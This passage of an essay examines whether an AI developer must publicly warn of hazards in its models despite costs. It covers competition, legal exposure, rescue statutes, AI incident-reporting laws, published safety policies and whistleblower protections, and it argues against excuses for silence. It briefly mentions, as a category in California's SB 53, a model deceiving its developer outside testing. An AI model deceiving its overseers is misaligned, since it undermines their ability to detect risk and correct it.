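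Miller thinks she may still have a humanitarian duty to save the others if she can do so at a reasonable cost. She would be at fault if she refused, but nobody could force her, and the swimmers she left behind couldn't say that she had wronged them. In another of his examples, a lifeguard won't go to a drowning bather until he has finished his beer and sandwich, so you swim out instead. You act on a humanitarian duty, and you can demand compensation from the lifeguard afterwards.

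Critics think this gives the victims too little. If the other four had never come to the beach, the fifth person would have had a strict duty to save all five swimmers. It seems strange that the presence of four people who do nothing can reduce her duty. Miller replies that principles of justice specify what we should do on the assumption that others will follow them too, and that other moral reasons apply instead when they don't. Michael Ridge asks how to divide the burden of other people's failure fairly between the remaining rescuers and the victims. His approach would presumably place nearly all of the burden on the rescuers when they could lose a little money and the victims could lose their lives.

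An AI company should normally warn on all of these views except Murphy's. The views differ about whether a government may force it to warn and whether it wrongs the people it fails to warn. This disagreement matters only if several companies could give the same warning. A developer whose own model creates the hazard has a particular responsibility for that model, so it is more like the lifeguard than the person who swims out in his place.

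If only one company knows of a hazard, Miller's theory gives some support to a strict duty, but his limits on that duty could exempt the company. He argues that the rescuer must normally be physically close to the victim, partly because a nearby victim usually depends on one particular person. He accepts that a distant victim can also depend on one person, as when a drone operator sees someone in danger whom only his drone can save. A company that alone knows of a hazard is in much the same position. But it never meets the people at risk, and Miller doubts that a remote encounter matters morally in the way that a meeting does.

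His account also suggests what a company should do if it fears bearing the cost of a warning alone. A bystander's first obligation may be to coordinate with the others. Five developers who know about a shared flaw could issue a joint statement, so that no customer has a reason to leave one of them for another. Or one developer could issue the warning for all five, and the others could share its costs. If the others refuse, or if there isn't time to ask them, the company is back in the position of the fifth rescuer.

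A company that tests its models thoroughly would still be at an unfair disadvantage, because it will find more hazards than a company that hardly looks, and so will have to give more warnings. Miller says that someone who avoids places where he might have to rescue people is "something of a moral louse", but doesn't breach a duty to anyone he might have saved. A developer that avoids testing a product it sells has less of an excuse. The careful company has good reason to resent this, but its complaint is against the developer that doesn't test, not the people at risk, who have done nothing unfair.

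### When everyone else keeps quiet

The company might also argue that silence is normal in its industry. In 1991, the ethicist Ronald Green argued that "everyone's doing it" can sometimes justify conduct that would otherwise be undesirable. Plausible conditions for this are that refraining would be an unfair burden, that it wouldn't lead others to refrain too, and that joining in doesn't seriously harm innocent people.

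Driving slightly above the speed limit on a busy motorway may meet these conditions. If everyone else is doing 75 miles an hour, a driver who insists on 65 won't slow the others down, and she may cause an accident.

A company isn't excused from warning of a hazard because its rivals hide the same flaw. The burden of speaking may well be unfair in that case, but silence leaves innocent people in danger, however many companies take part in it. A warning may also end the rivals' silence, since customers who read it will ask them whether their models have the flaw. If the company is right that all its rivals are hiding the hazard, its warning may protect their users as well as its own.

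### A less careful company in the lead

A company may claim that warning of a hazard would let a less careful rival take the lead. That claim concerns harm to the public, so it could count even if the company has no right to favour itself. But the company has to show that the warning would cause the rival to take the lead and that the rival is less careful.

A 0.5% fall in value seems unlikely to end the example company's lead. The day after the warning, it would have the same models, computers and researchers. Much of the $2.5 billion loss represents sales it would have made over several years, not cash it already had. If the company is six months ahead, it would have to explain how slightly lower sales would set it back six months. A small company that depends on raising money next month could have a better argument.

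The company also needs evidence that the rival is less careful, such as a record of releasing models without testing them. Its low opinion of the rival isn't enough, because the rival may think the same about it. If each company keeps quiet to stop the other from taking the lead, the public learns about neither company's hazards.

The claim that a warning would cause a company to lose its lead often confuses warning of a hazard with halting training. A company that stops training models for eight months could easily lose a six-month lead, but it can warn people about a hazard without stopping. A government might respond to the warning by ordering the company to stop while its rival carries on, in which case the warning would indirectly cause the loss. But the company can tell officials about the rival and argue that they should treat both alike. If it hides the hazard to prevent the order,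 it takes that decision away from the government.

Silence may even make a careless rival more dangerous, because it is less likely to have found the hazard in its own model. The rival and its customers therefore particularly need the warning. If the details would help the rival build something more dangerous, the company has reason to report the hazard to a government in confidence rather than stay silent.

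The argument is easy to abuse because the company can predict as large a harm as it likes. Suppose a warning would protect 900 people on average. The company says there is a 5% chance that warning would lose it the lead, a 50% chance that the new leader would be less careful, and a 10% chance that this carelessness would cause a disaster the company would have prevented. Multiplied together, these give a 0.25% chance that warning would lead to the disaster. If the disaster would harm a million people, silence protects 2,500 on average and seems better than warning. If the company had assumed 100,000 people instead, silence would protect only 250. Nobody can check most of these figures, and with a large enough disaster the same calculation would justify hiding almost anything.

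This doesn't prove the calculation is wrong, since very large disasters are possible. But many people would reject this reasoning in an ordinary rescue. Miller imagines a man hurrying to catch a weekly plane to Africa, where he will direct famine relief, who passes a drowning child on the way. If he stops, he will miss the plane and more people will die. Miller thinks he must still save the child, even if he is certain about the consequences. Someone who thinks only about total harm would disagree, but could still advise stopping in practice, because the rescue is much more certain to work than a plan that depends on later events.

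The AI company's plan depends on many more later events than the relief worker's. The company would need strong evidence for each of its figures, and it should show that evidence to someone with no financial interest in the answer. A confidential report to a government would let officials check the argument, but that report would itself be a warning.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI treat competition

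Anthropic and OpenAI have published safety policies that let them respond to less careful rivals. These policies mainly concern pausing development and choosing safeguards to prevent a model from causing harm. They don't excuse a company from disclosing a hazard on the grounds that disclosure might benefit a rival.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, explains that this commitment applied regardless of what other developers did. The new version drops that unilateral commitment because, Anthropic argues, the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the company reasons, the least careful would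 set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this scenario hasn't occurred yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. Its promises to delay now depend partly on competition:

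| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
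| One competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances its three promises don't cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, retains those promises and adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in such cases.

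The duty to disclose depends much less on rivals. Anthropic promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk that other developers already create. If Anthropic uses that comparison to justify going ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high, the report must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how this affected the decision, and what the company did to raise public awareness of the risks.

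The policy has gaps that a company could use to avoid an awkward warning. It covers only catastrophic risks, so a flaw that helps criminals defraud people would probably fall outside it. A report every few months is far too slow for a flaw that criminals will exploit within days. Anthropic may also remove trade secrets and "other confidential business information" from the public report, which could include facts that would help a competitor. But since July it has had to disclose that each such redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason.

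OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has a narrower clause about competition. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer has produced a system with dangerous capabilities and hasn't adopted comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support its claim that they are.

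Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it. The criticism is understandable, because a company that only has to stay ahead of the least careful developer could end up with weak safeguards. But the clause doesn't help a company that wants to stay silent. OpenAI can't use it in secret and has to confirm what a rival has done, whereas a company that refuses to warn usually relies on what a rival might do later.

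OpenAI also promises separately in the framework that, for major deployments, it will publish what it tested, what the tests found and why it decided to release the model, though it may redact or summarise this to protect intellectual property or safety. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise promises to keep publishing findings with each frontier model release. Because these promises are tied to releases, they may not cover a hazard that OpenAI finds in a model it never releases or in somebody else's product.

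OpenAI may change the clause. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework to a new model, Astra, and linked to the April 2025 announcement.

Both companies have thus accepted that they may have to explain themselves publicly when competition affects their precautions. Either would find it hard to argue that competition excuses it from explaining. However, these policies are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. The companies may also owe more than they were willing to promise.

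### A rule for every developer

If competition makes warnings expensive, the obvious remedy is to require the same warnings from everyone. Suppose a government orders all developers to test for the example company's hazard and publish the results by the same date. Rivals with the same flaw then have to disclose it to their customers too. The company no longer loses $0.9 billion to those rivals, so the warning costs it $1.6 billion. The saving may be a little smaller, because some customers who would have switched might stop buying such products.

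The company would still lose $0.1 billion to a rival whose product really is free of the hazard. A good rule wouldn't prevent this, since such losses give developers a reason to make safer products. The rule also wouldn't remove the cost of compensating people or the loss of buyers who decide to do without the product.

A common deadline might also calm investors, who reacted worse to early recalls in the study by Chen and colleagues. Investors can infer less about any one developer from a report that every developer has to file on the same day.

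The rule must require testing as well as disclosure, or it will reward developers for not looking for hazards. It must also cover the developers the company is worried about, which may be in other countries. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which frontier developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. It also recommends that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. Some common rules already exist, and OpenAI has published a separate governance framework that relates its practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

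If a company stays silent about a hazard only because its rivals do, it should want a law requiring all of them to warn of it, and it should be willing to join a voluntary agreement to do so until there is one. A company that blames competition for its silence while lobbying against such a law probably has some other reason for not wanting to warn.

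## Legal exposure

The example company can cite a loss of at most $1.3 billion, excluding sales that depended on buyers' ignorance and sales that rivals would gain. Most of this is legal, with $0.8 billion in compensation for people it has already hurt and $0.2 billion for groundless claims. Two other legal concerns don't appear in its accounts: officers and staff may risk prosecution, dismissal or a lawsuit, and a law or contract may forbid disclosure. A company can call all four "legal exposure", but some are much better reasons for keeping quiet than others.

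### Debts the company already owes

Suppose you scrape a parked car and nobody sees you. If you leave your phone number, you will have to pay $500 for the repair. That expense doesn't excuse you from leaving a note, because you owe the owner $500 whether or not she finds out who you are. The company likewise already owes the $0.8 billion to the people it injured, and by warning them it only lets them know that they can claim it.

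The payment counts as a cost of warning under Collins's opportunity-cost rule. But a cost condition protects people from having to give up too much of what is theirs, and the company has no right to this money. Counting the payment would also be absurd. If the company had injured ten times as many people, it would owe $8 billion, and this part of its excuse for not warning anyone else would be ten times as strong.

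A company owes its victims the same compensation however unlikely they are to learn what hurt them, just as the driver who scraped the car owes the same amount even if he may have a 90% chance of getting away with it. Suppose the compensation would total $800 million and there is only a 10% chance that the victims will ever find out. Silence then has an expected cost of $80 million. Warning makes the full payment certain, which adds $720 million, so a board might be tempted to say nothing. But that $720 million is what the company gains from its victims' ignorance.

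The objection is more convincing when the company honestly doubts that it owes anything. It may not know whether a court would blame it or the criminal who misused its model. If its lawyers think it has a 50% chance of losing, it can't treat the $0.8 billion as a certain debt. But the company can announce the hazard and still deny liability in court. It gives up only the chance that nobody will ever sue, and it has no right to that either.

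A company can also owe money without being at fault, because product liability law sometimes makes a seller pay for injuries that it took all reasonable care to prevent.

Penalties are harder to judge because they can far exceed the harm. If punitive damages raised the bill for $0.8 billion of harm to $5 billion, the company could fairly object to any part of the increase that was out of proportion to what it did. Its objection to a penalty for hiding the hazard would be much weaker, because that penalty will probably grow if the company keeps the hazard hidden.

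Silence can also increase the compensation a company owes. If the product causes $20 million of injuries a month, waiting six months adds $120 million. Meanwhile, the legal time limit for suing may run out for some earlier victims. A company that delays until then avoids paying them but wrongs them a second time.

### Claims without merit

The $0.2 billion for groundless claims is different because the company doesn't owe it to anyone. Some people will blame the hazard for losses it didn't cause, and the company will have to pay lawyers to answer them. It may settle some of these claims because fighting them would cost more. An impartial official would regard the legal fees as a waste and the settlements as unfair, so the company may cite both as reasons not to warn.

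The company can reduce this cost by stating in the warning exactly which versions of the product have the flaw, between which dates and with what effects. People whose losses have another cause will then find it harder to sue. These people might also sue if the hazard came to light without a warning. If there is a 60% chance that it would, warning adds only $80 million to the expected cost of groundless claims.

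If the company leaves out the $0.8 billion it owes, it can cite at most $0.5 billion. That is 0.1% of its value, or $1 for a saver with $1,000 in its shares. Groundless claims account for 40 cents of that dollar.

### What rescue statutes excuse

Several legal systems require bystanders to help people in danger. The exceptions in their statutes show which costs legislators thought serious enough to excuse someone from helping.

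France has one of the strictest laws. Article 223-6 of its penal code punishes anyone who wilfully fails to help a person in danger, directly or by calling for help, when they could do so without risk to themselves or others. The penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €75,000 (quoted in English in Friedland, *Sustainability, Public Health, and the Corporate Duty to Assist*, 2015). The danger must be grave and imminent, and the witness must know about it, according to Service-Public.fr's *What is non-assistance to anyone in danger?* (2020).

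Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms requires everyone to help a person whose life is in peril, except when helping would endanger the rescuer or a third person, or when the rescuer has "another valid reason" not to. Canada's Law Reform Commission proposed a national offence with a similar exception. Parliament never adopted it, which Linden regrets in *Toward Tort Liability for Bad Samaritans*.

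Section 323c of the German criminal code requires people to give whatever help can reasonably be expected of them in the circumstances. It mentions two exceptions: considerable danger to oneself and the violation of other important duties. Wir helfen jetzt, a public information service, gives the example of a parent who would have to leave her children alone to help. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, but Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue* reports a case in which the court imposed fines of €2,400 to €3,600.

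None of these laws mentions lost money or lawsuits. The French exception, which concerns risk, would be the hardest for a company to use. Quebec's would be the easiest, because a court would have to decide what counts as a valid reason. Even so, it would be strange for a court to excuse a company for staying silent because a warning would have meant paying the people it had injured.

The statutes are only a rough guide. Legislators wrote them with emergencies such as road accidents in mind, and Quebec's charter refers to "physical assistance". Friedland argues that the duty to help should extend to companies, in proportion to how well placed they are to help without undue risk. But this is a moral argument built on the statutes, and a prosecutor would probably struggle to convict an AI developer for failing to warn strangers of a flaw.

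### Whether fear of prosecution is an excuse

German courts have considered a harder case, in which helping someone may send the helper to prison. In a case that reached the Federal Court of Justice (BGH 1993), two men entered a house where eighteen people lived. One pushed a pram against the wooden staircase, poured heating oil over it and set it on fire. Residents discovered the fire and put it out. The trial court couldn't establish which man had started it or whether the other had taken part, so it acquitted both of attempted arson.

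The BGH set the acquittals aside and ordered a new trial because the lower court should also have considered whether the men had failed to help. It said they could have put out the fire or given a warning, either by alerting the residents or by calling for help. Drawing attention to the fire might have led to their prosecution, but the BGH held that this risk does not, in principle, release anyone from the duty to help.

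Legal scholars distinguish between people who caused the danger and people who only saw it. Heinrich (2025), in *Unterlassene Hilfeleistung; Behinderung von hilfeleistenden Personen, § 323c StGB*, reports the prevailing view that whoever caused an accident, even innocently, must help despite the risk of prosecution for offences connected with it. If the offence is unrelated to the accident, one has to weigh its seriousness against the danger to the victim, and the right against self-incrimination counts for much more than when the offence is connected.

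Rath, in *Unterlassene Hilfeleistung*, makes the same distinction and explains it by the principle that the closer people are to an emergency, the more readily they must put their own interests aside. A driver who has knocked down a cyclist is closer than a passer-by. A mere witness normally doesn't have to expose himself to prosecution, unless he faces only a minor punishment and the victim is in serious physical danger. Even when he is excused from that, he can be expected to call for help anonymously if this hardly increases his risk.

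Suppose an engineer breaks into a rival's computers and finds a flaw that could shut down hospital equipment. She didn't create the flaw, and reporting it under her name could get her prosecuted for the break-in. On Rath's view, she could perhaps withhold her name, but she would still have to report the flaw anonymously. A developer whose own model contains the flaw is like the driver who hit the cyclist and has much less of an excuse.

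In *Übungsfall*, a model answer to a law exam, Steinberg and Schönemann (2015) consider what someone who wrongfully caused a danger would have to give up to prevent the harm. A tired driver who has been drinking hits a pedestrian, realises that the man will die without help, and drives away for fear of the consequences. They conclude that the driver is guilty of killing the man by failing to save him. His interest in escaping detection doesn't outweigh a life that he has a very good chance of saving, especially since he could have called for help anonymously. If he couldn't have avoided the collision even when sober and rested, they would not find him guilty of killing the man by failing to save him, though he would still have the general duty to help.

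German law protects some people who hide their own crimes. The BGH noted that people who take part in a planned crime have no duty to report it. According to a case summary on HRRS, the law also doesn't punish someone who obstructs justice to escape punishment himself. So a person may often keep quiet about what he did, but he may not leave others in danger to do so. Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (1976), was a little more cautious, holding that defending oneself can sometimes make helping too much to ask, but that fear of prosecution doesn't always do so.

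French law once drew a similar line. The old penal code had a rule about coming forward with evidence that an accused person was innocent, but it exempted the person guilty of the act being prosecuted. *McClure v. United States Lines Co* (1964), a US federal court decision, quotes this exemption. The duty to help someone in danger had no such exemption, and Friedland notes that France has used that duty to convict people who fled accidents.

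An AI company can usually warn users of a hazard without admitting wrongdoing. For example, it can tell them that a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, and how to avoid this, without saying which manager ignored the test results. Investigators may ask about the manager later, but that is no reason to let patients follow the advice.

### Hit-and-run laws and *California v. Byers*

Hit-and-run laws go further by requiring drivers to identify themselves. California prosecuted Jonathan Byers for overtaking illegally and for failing to stop and give his name after an accident. He argued that the second charge violated the Fifth Amendment, under which nobody has to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. The California Supreme Court thought drivers should have to stop, but prosecutors should not be able to use the information they gave against them.

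In *California v. Byers* (1971), the US Supreme Court rejected this restriction by five votes to four. Four justices in the majority reasoned that the law applied to all drivers, most of whom had committed no crime, and that it mainly helped people settle who should pay for the damage. They regarded giving one's name and address as an essentially neutral act. Justice Harlan, who cast the fifth vote, accepted that Byers ran a real risk of incriminating himself, but thought the state's need for the information outweighed it. The dissenters thought the law plainly forced drivers to help convict themselves.

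The law in *Byers* only required a driver to give a name and address. A company that published its internal tests might reveal what it knew, when it knew it and who decided to ignore it. *Byers* therefore gives little support to a law that would make an individual executive publish such tests.

A company has no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, as the Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court held that an employee who keeps a corporation's records must hand them over even if they incriminate him. These rulings fit the view that a company lacks the permission people have to protect themselves.

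### Officers and staff

An executive who hid test results from a regulator may be prosecuted if the hazard becomes public. Unlike the company, she has a life to protect, and prison would be terrible for her. But it would be a punishment for hiding the results. Even if her fear of prison excused her from speaking, a colleague could issue the company's warning, and the risk to her wouldn't excuse her colleagues from doing so.

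An engineer who has done nothing wrong may lose her job and her shares if she tells the public about the hazard against orders. These losses are large and undeserved, so they could excuse her from speaking publicly, though probably not from making an anonymous report if she can do so safely. They don't excuse the company from warning the public, because it would be imposing the losses itself and could remove most of the risk by promising not to retaliate and paying her legal fees.

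Directors may also fear that shareholders will sue them for giving a warning, but courts seldom overrule a board that had a rational business reason.

### The duty to warn after a sale

The common law of the United States and Canada generally doesn't require anyone to rescue a stranger. Linden reports that scholars have condemned this rule for more than a century, and that Vermont, Rhode Island, Hawaii, Wisconsin and Minnesota have passed general rescue laws. One common-law exception covers people whose own conduct created the risk. A developer may therefore have a legal duty to deal with a hazard in its own model even where a bystander would have none.

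Sellers may have a more specific duty to warn of dangers that they discover after a sale. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and academics, described it in a 1998 restatement of product liability law that many US courts follow. A seller has to warn if a reasonable person in its position would, which depends on four conditions:

1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
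2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can assume that they don't know of the risk.
3. A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The fourth condition concerns cost, so its effect depends on what counts as a burden. The Institute's comments discuss the expense of tracing and contacting users, which can be high years after a sale. They don't treat compensation for earlier injuries as part of the burden. If courts counted it, a seller's duty to warn would weaken as its product hurt more people.

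The second condition could help the example company, which can't identify the people at risk. The company might persuade a court that it had no duty of this kind, especially to strangers who never used its product. It would still have a moral duty, since a public statement could protect them. There is also some doubt about whether an AI model counts as a product. In the European Union, the new Product Liability Directive removes much of that doubt by covering software. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

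### Using a warning as evidence

A company may worry that victims' lawyers will treat its warning as an admission. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence partly prevents this. If someone takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person can't use that measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. For example, if a model injures someone in March and the company adds a warning in May, the victim can't use the May warning to prove that the company should have given one in March. Without the rule, companies would have a reason to leave dangerous products as they were.

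The rule doesn't stop lawyers from using the later measure for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. They can also usually demand the internal tests that led to the warning. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the state's similar rule doesn't apply when someone sues over a defective product without alleging negligence. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to risk many more lawsuits by refusing to improve its product just to keep evidence out of one case.

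Good records can also help a company. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that documenting safety work reduces the liability of responsible AI developers. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that evidence of good governance can reduce an operator's exposure to liability and help it get insurance. This is plausible for a company that acts on a hazard it finds, but if the company does nothing, the same records could be the most damaging evidence in the case.

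### Incident-reporting laws for AI

Some governments now require AI developers to report certain incidents. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, Mondaq reported in April. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is capable enough to fall into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to Kierans and colleagues.

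| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Time allowed for a report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | No undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

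The European Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice for developers gives more exact deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. A separate duty to report incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use for hiring, will start later. The National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed the first high-risk duties to December 2027.

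These laws would miss many hazards that a company should warn about. SB 53 covers deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or the developer loses control of it. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The law expressly excludes a fall in share value from that damage. The only category that requires no injury or damage is a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that shows catastrophic risk has increased. The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires harm to have already happened. A developer that finds a flaw before anyone exploits it may therefore have no incident to report, even though a warning would do the most good at that point.

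A company that reports a hazard confidentially to officials may avoid most of the sales it would lose by announcing the hazard publicly, because the laws keep some information from the public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so journalists and rivals can't get them through a records request. EU officials have to protect trade secrets in the information they receive. New York lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. But the people at risk may not hear of a hazard reported confidentially unless officials pass on the warning.

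SB 53 does little to make silence more expensive. A fine of $1 million is 0.04% of the $2.5 billion that the example company would lose by warning the public. The European fine could matter more. If the company's turnover is $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million. With that added to the $6 billion the company would lose if the hazard came out, warning would save it money whenever the chance of exposure was above 38%, compared with 42% without the fine. A $1 million fine would barely change the 42% threshold.

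A reporting law may also increase the risk of lawsuits. Linden describes a recent rule for US courts. If a statute requires someone to protect others, a court may rely on it when deciding whether that person had a duty towards the victims. A court could conceivably apply this rule to an AI reporting law, which might make it easier for victims of a hazard to sue a company that illegally failed to report it. This would raise the cost of silence far more than SB 53's fine does, but only if judges decided that the legislature meant to protect those victims.

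On balance, the laws seem to lower the cost of a confidential report and slightly raise the cost of silence. They do little to reduce the cost of a public warning, since none of them cancels the compensation a company owes or stops customers from leaving. Limiting liability would go further, and Kierans and colleagues suggest that a cap like the one the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets on nuclear operators' liability for an accident could encourage AI developers to adopt stricter safety standards. But a cap doesn't reduce the damage an accident can do, so somebody else bears whatever the company doesn't pay. If a government wants to reward companies for speaking early, it would be fairer to reduce their fines and leave the victims' compensation alone.

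### Laws and contracts that forbid disclosure

A law that forbids disclosure can be a good reason not to publish something. A government may classify details of a model's ability to help design weapons, and a company that published them could endanger people as well as break the law. But such laws usually forbid only telling particular people particular facts. The company can still report the hazard to officials with the right clearance, and often it can tell the public that a danger exists without giving details.

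Contracts with other businesses are a weaker reason not to warn. Suppose a developer tests a bank's software, promises to keep the results secret and finds a flaw that exposes customers' savings. The bank is entitled to rely on that promise, so the developer should first ask it to fix the flaw or warn its customers. If the bank refuses, the developer may still owe the customers a warning, because they never agreed to the promise. The developer might have to pay damages for breaking the contract, although a court may refuse to enforce a promise to hide a serious danger. The developer could have avoided the problem by insisting on a safety exception when it signed.

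A company's confidentiality agreements with its own staff do not excuse it from warning of a hazard, because it wrote the agreements and can release people from them at any time. The same applies to slow internal committees that prevent an urgent warning. The company should change its own rules if they stop it from speaking.

For an employee, however, the agreement can be a serious obstacle. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to take away shares that departing employees had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI then said it would not cancel anyone's shares and released former employees from the promise.

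On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and six signed anonymously. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't protect them enough, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

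The letter asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, to create a way to report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to support open criticism. It also asked them not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed. The signatories accepted that staff should protect trade secrets and first try an anonymous process if an adequate one exists.

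Governments and companies have since met some of these demands. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and from punishing employees who report one. The danger doesn't have to involve a breach of the law, so the statute fills part of the gap the letter described. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report. Anthropic promised in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy not to impose agreements that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

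The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and employees can't sign away its protection. The law protects people who report to the authorities and, in some circumstances, to the public, for example when they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest. New York's RAISE Act has no comparable protections for staff, but the state's labour law already protects employees who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

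California's protection is narrower than the letter's demands. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who sees an alarming email may not qualify. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not statements to the press. It also applies to catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53, so it wouldn't cover most flaws that help criminals defraud people. A company can close these gaps for its own staff by changing their contracts.

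## How large a cost a company must accept

The example company can cite at most $0.5 billion of the $2.5 billion that its warning would cost. Someone who thinks a company has no right to its customers would count only the $0.2 billion in groundless claims, while the company may insist on counting the full $2.5 billion. Whether any of these sums excuses silence depends on how much good the warning would do and how much extra weight, if any, the company may give its own losses.

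### Weights that stay fixed and weights that grow

Scheffler's proposal is the simplest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would let you give your own good more weight than other people's, perhaps up to ten times as much. With that limit, if helping would lower your well-being by one unit, you could refuse if other people would gain ten units but would have to help if they would gain eleven.

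If you counted your own interests twice as heavily as other people's, you would still have to make large sacrifices, but at 100 times you would have to make very few. Some philosophers doubt that any single weight suits every case. At a weight of ten, you would have to die to save eleven strangers, which many people would find too much to ask. Yet you could also leave ten people with headaches to avoid having one yourself, which seems selfish.

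Frances Kamm and Theron Pummer suggest that the weight you may give your own loss can grow with its size. In the encyclopedia's illustration, you may refuse to suffer a headache unless the benefit to others is at least five times as great, but you may refuse to lose your legs or your life unless the benefit is twenty or thirty times as great.

To apply this to a company, one has to decide whose loss sets the weight. No single person bears the whole $2.5 billion loss. If the weight depends on how badly a loss hurts the person who bears it, most of the $2.5 billion gets a low weight. The small saver loses $5, which counts as only $25 even when multiplied by five, and the founder can easily afford her much larger loss. A salesperson who loses her only income has a better claim to a heavy weight.

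### Ceilings

A ceiling is a loss so great that you never have to accept it, however much good accepting it would do. The encyclopedia's example is being tortured to death, which you might never have to accept even to save many lives.

Some philosophers set a much lower limit. In *The Implications of Failing to Assist*, Barry and Øverland (2014) assume that a bystander doesn't have to bear more than a moderate cost, which might include a broken limb but not the loss of a limb, a home or retirement savings.

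A ceiling on what a company can lose is harder to defend. Suppose no company had to lose more than 1% of its value. The example company would still have to warn, because its ceiling would be $5 billion. But a company worth $2 billion could keep quiet whenever a warning would cost it more than $20 million, even if the hazard could kill a million people. The people in danger would then have less protection just because the hazard came from a smaller company.

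A limit on the losses one must accept is more plausible for a company's employees than for the company itself. It may be too much to ask an employee to lose her home so that her company can warn strangers. But the company can usually prevent this by paying her, so her limit is a reason to compensate her rather than to stay silent.

### Working out the example

Suppose the hazard could kill 100,000 people and a warning would cut the chance of this from 3% to 2%. The warning would prevent 1,000 deaths on average. Governments often put a money value on preventing a death, for example when deciding whether to pay for a safer road junction. At $10 million a death, this warning is worth $10 billion. Suppose also that if the company kept quiet, nobody would ever discover the hazard and the company would lose nothing.

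The company must warn if the benefit is greater than the cost multiplied by its weight. The table also covers a warning that would prevent only 100 deaths on average, a benefit worth $1 billion.

| Cost counted | Weight | Weighted cost | 1,000 deaths prevented ($10 billion) | 100 deaths prevented ($1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All $2.5 billion | 1 | $2.5 billion | Must warn | May stay silent |
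| All $2.5 billion | 10 | $25 billion | May stay silent | May stay silent |
| $0.5 billion | 1 | $0.5 billion | Must warn | Must warn |
| $0.5 billion | 10 | $5 billion | Must warn | May stay silent |
| $0.2 billion | 1 | $0.2 billion | Must warn | Must warn |
| $0.2 billion | 10 | $2 billion | Must warn | May stay silent |

When the warning would prevent 1,000 deaths, the company may stay silent only if it counts every dollar and gives each one ten times its normal weight. The weight must be at least four if the company counts all $2.5 billion, and at least 20 if it counts $0.5 billion.

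When the warning would prevent just 100 deaths, the company has to warn only if most of its losses don't count and the rest get no extra weight (a weight of one). People who deny that companies may favour themselves would use a weight of one, so for them the answer depends entirely on which losses count.

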